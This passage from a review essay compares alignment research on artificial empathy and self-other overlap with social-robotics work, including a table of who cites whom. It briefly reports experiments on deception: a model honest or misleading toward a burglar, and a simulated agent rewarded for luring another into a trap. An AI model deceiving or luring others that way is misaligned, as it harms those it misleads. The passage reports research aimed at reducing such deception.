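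These are large reductions for about an hour of training, but it is less clear what the models learned. The sentences about the model itself presumably lead it to name the room with the item it wants, so it may have just learned to name the same room for Bob. A test in which Bob wanted the cheap object would help distinguish this from honesty. The main test also does not measure kindness, since the "honest" answer helps a burglar.

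The researchers got a similar result with simulated agents. After overlap training, an agent rewarded for luring another into a trap behaved much more like one that had never had that incentive, even though the reward was still in place.

De Waal's Russian doll model of empathy suggests a limit to this method. The method strengthens something like the model's innermost layer, the matching of self and other, but concern and perspective-taking depend on keeping the two distinct. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise this risk and plan to preserve useful distinctions between self and other in larger experiments.

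*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) examines whether small networks can develop such shared patterns without being trained to produce them. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, address the earlier step of identifying what in the world has goals at all. Their program uses an agent trained to collect food as a guide to how agents behave. It then observes a different agent heading for the edge of a grid while a decoy moves at random. After 35 rounds of practice, the program's imitation of the real agent performed almost as well as the original. It could therefore identify a goal it had never pursued itself. Kuhn and colleagues say that a system that combined the other's goals with its own would tend to care for others, but they haven't built that part. How much it cared would depend on how someone chose to combine the goals.

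### Who cited whom

The reference lists of these papers offer a rough check on whether the two communities read each other.

| Work | What it kept from earlier research | What it left out | Earlier work on machines it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Imagining oneself in another's place | Emotions and their expression | Winfield's robot, *Moral Machines*; no empathic agents |
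| Feng and colleagues | Artificial pain, learned mirroring | Conversation, users' ratings | Asada, Watanabe's robot, the iCat |
| Carauleanu and colleagues | Shared representations of self and other | Bodies, caregivers, emotional display | Empathic DQN; no social robots or virtual agents among related work |
| Kuhn and colleagues | Using oneself as a model of others | Emotions, helping | Self-other overlap; no social robots or virtual agents |

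Kuhn and colleagues use Asada's term "artificial empathy" without citing him. Lim and Yalçin, in turn, cite no alignment work among the 22 references in their chapter, although their warning about robots driven to reduce their own pain would be familiar to alignment researchers.

A handful of papers can't establish the habits of two fields, and Zeng's group clearly read both. Bussmann and colleagues knew Winfield's work well enough to notice that his consequence engine resembled an existing kind of reinforcement learning, and they called for more cooperation with machine ethics. Like them, Winfield was trying to stop a machine from harming others while it pursues its own task. The designers of EMMA and the iCat were not working on that problem, so the missing citations seem to be a result of different aims rather than a separate reason that this research did not become an alignment programme.
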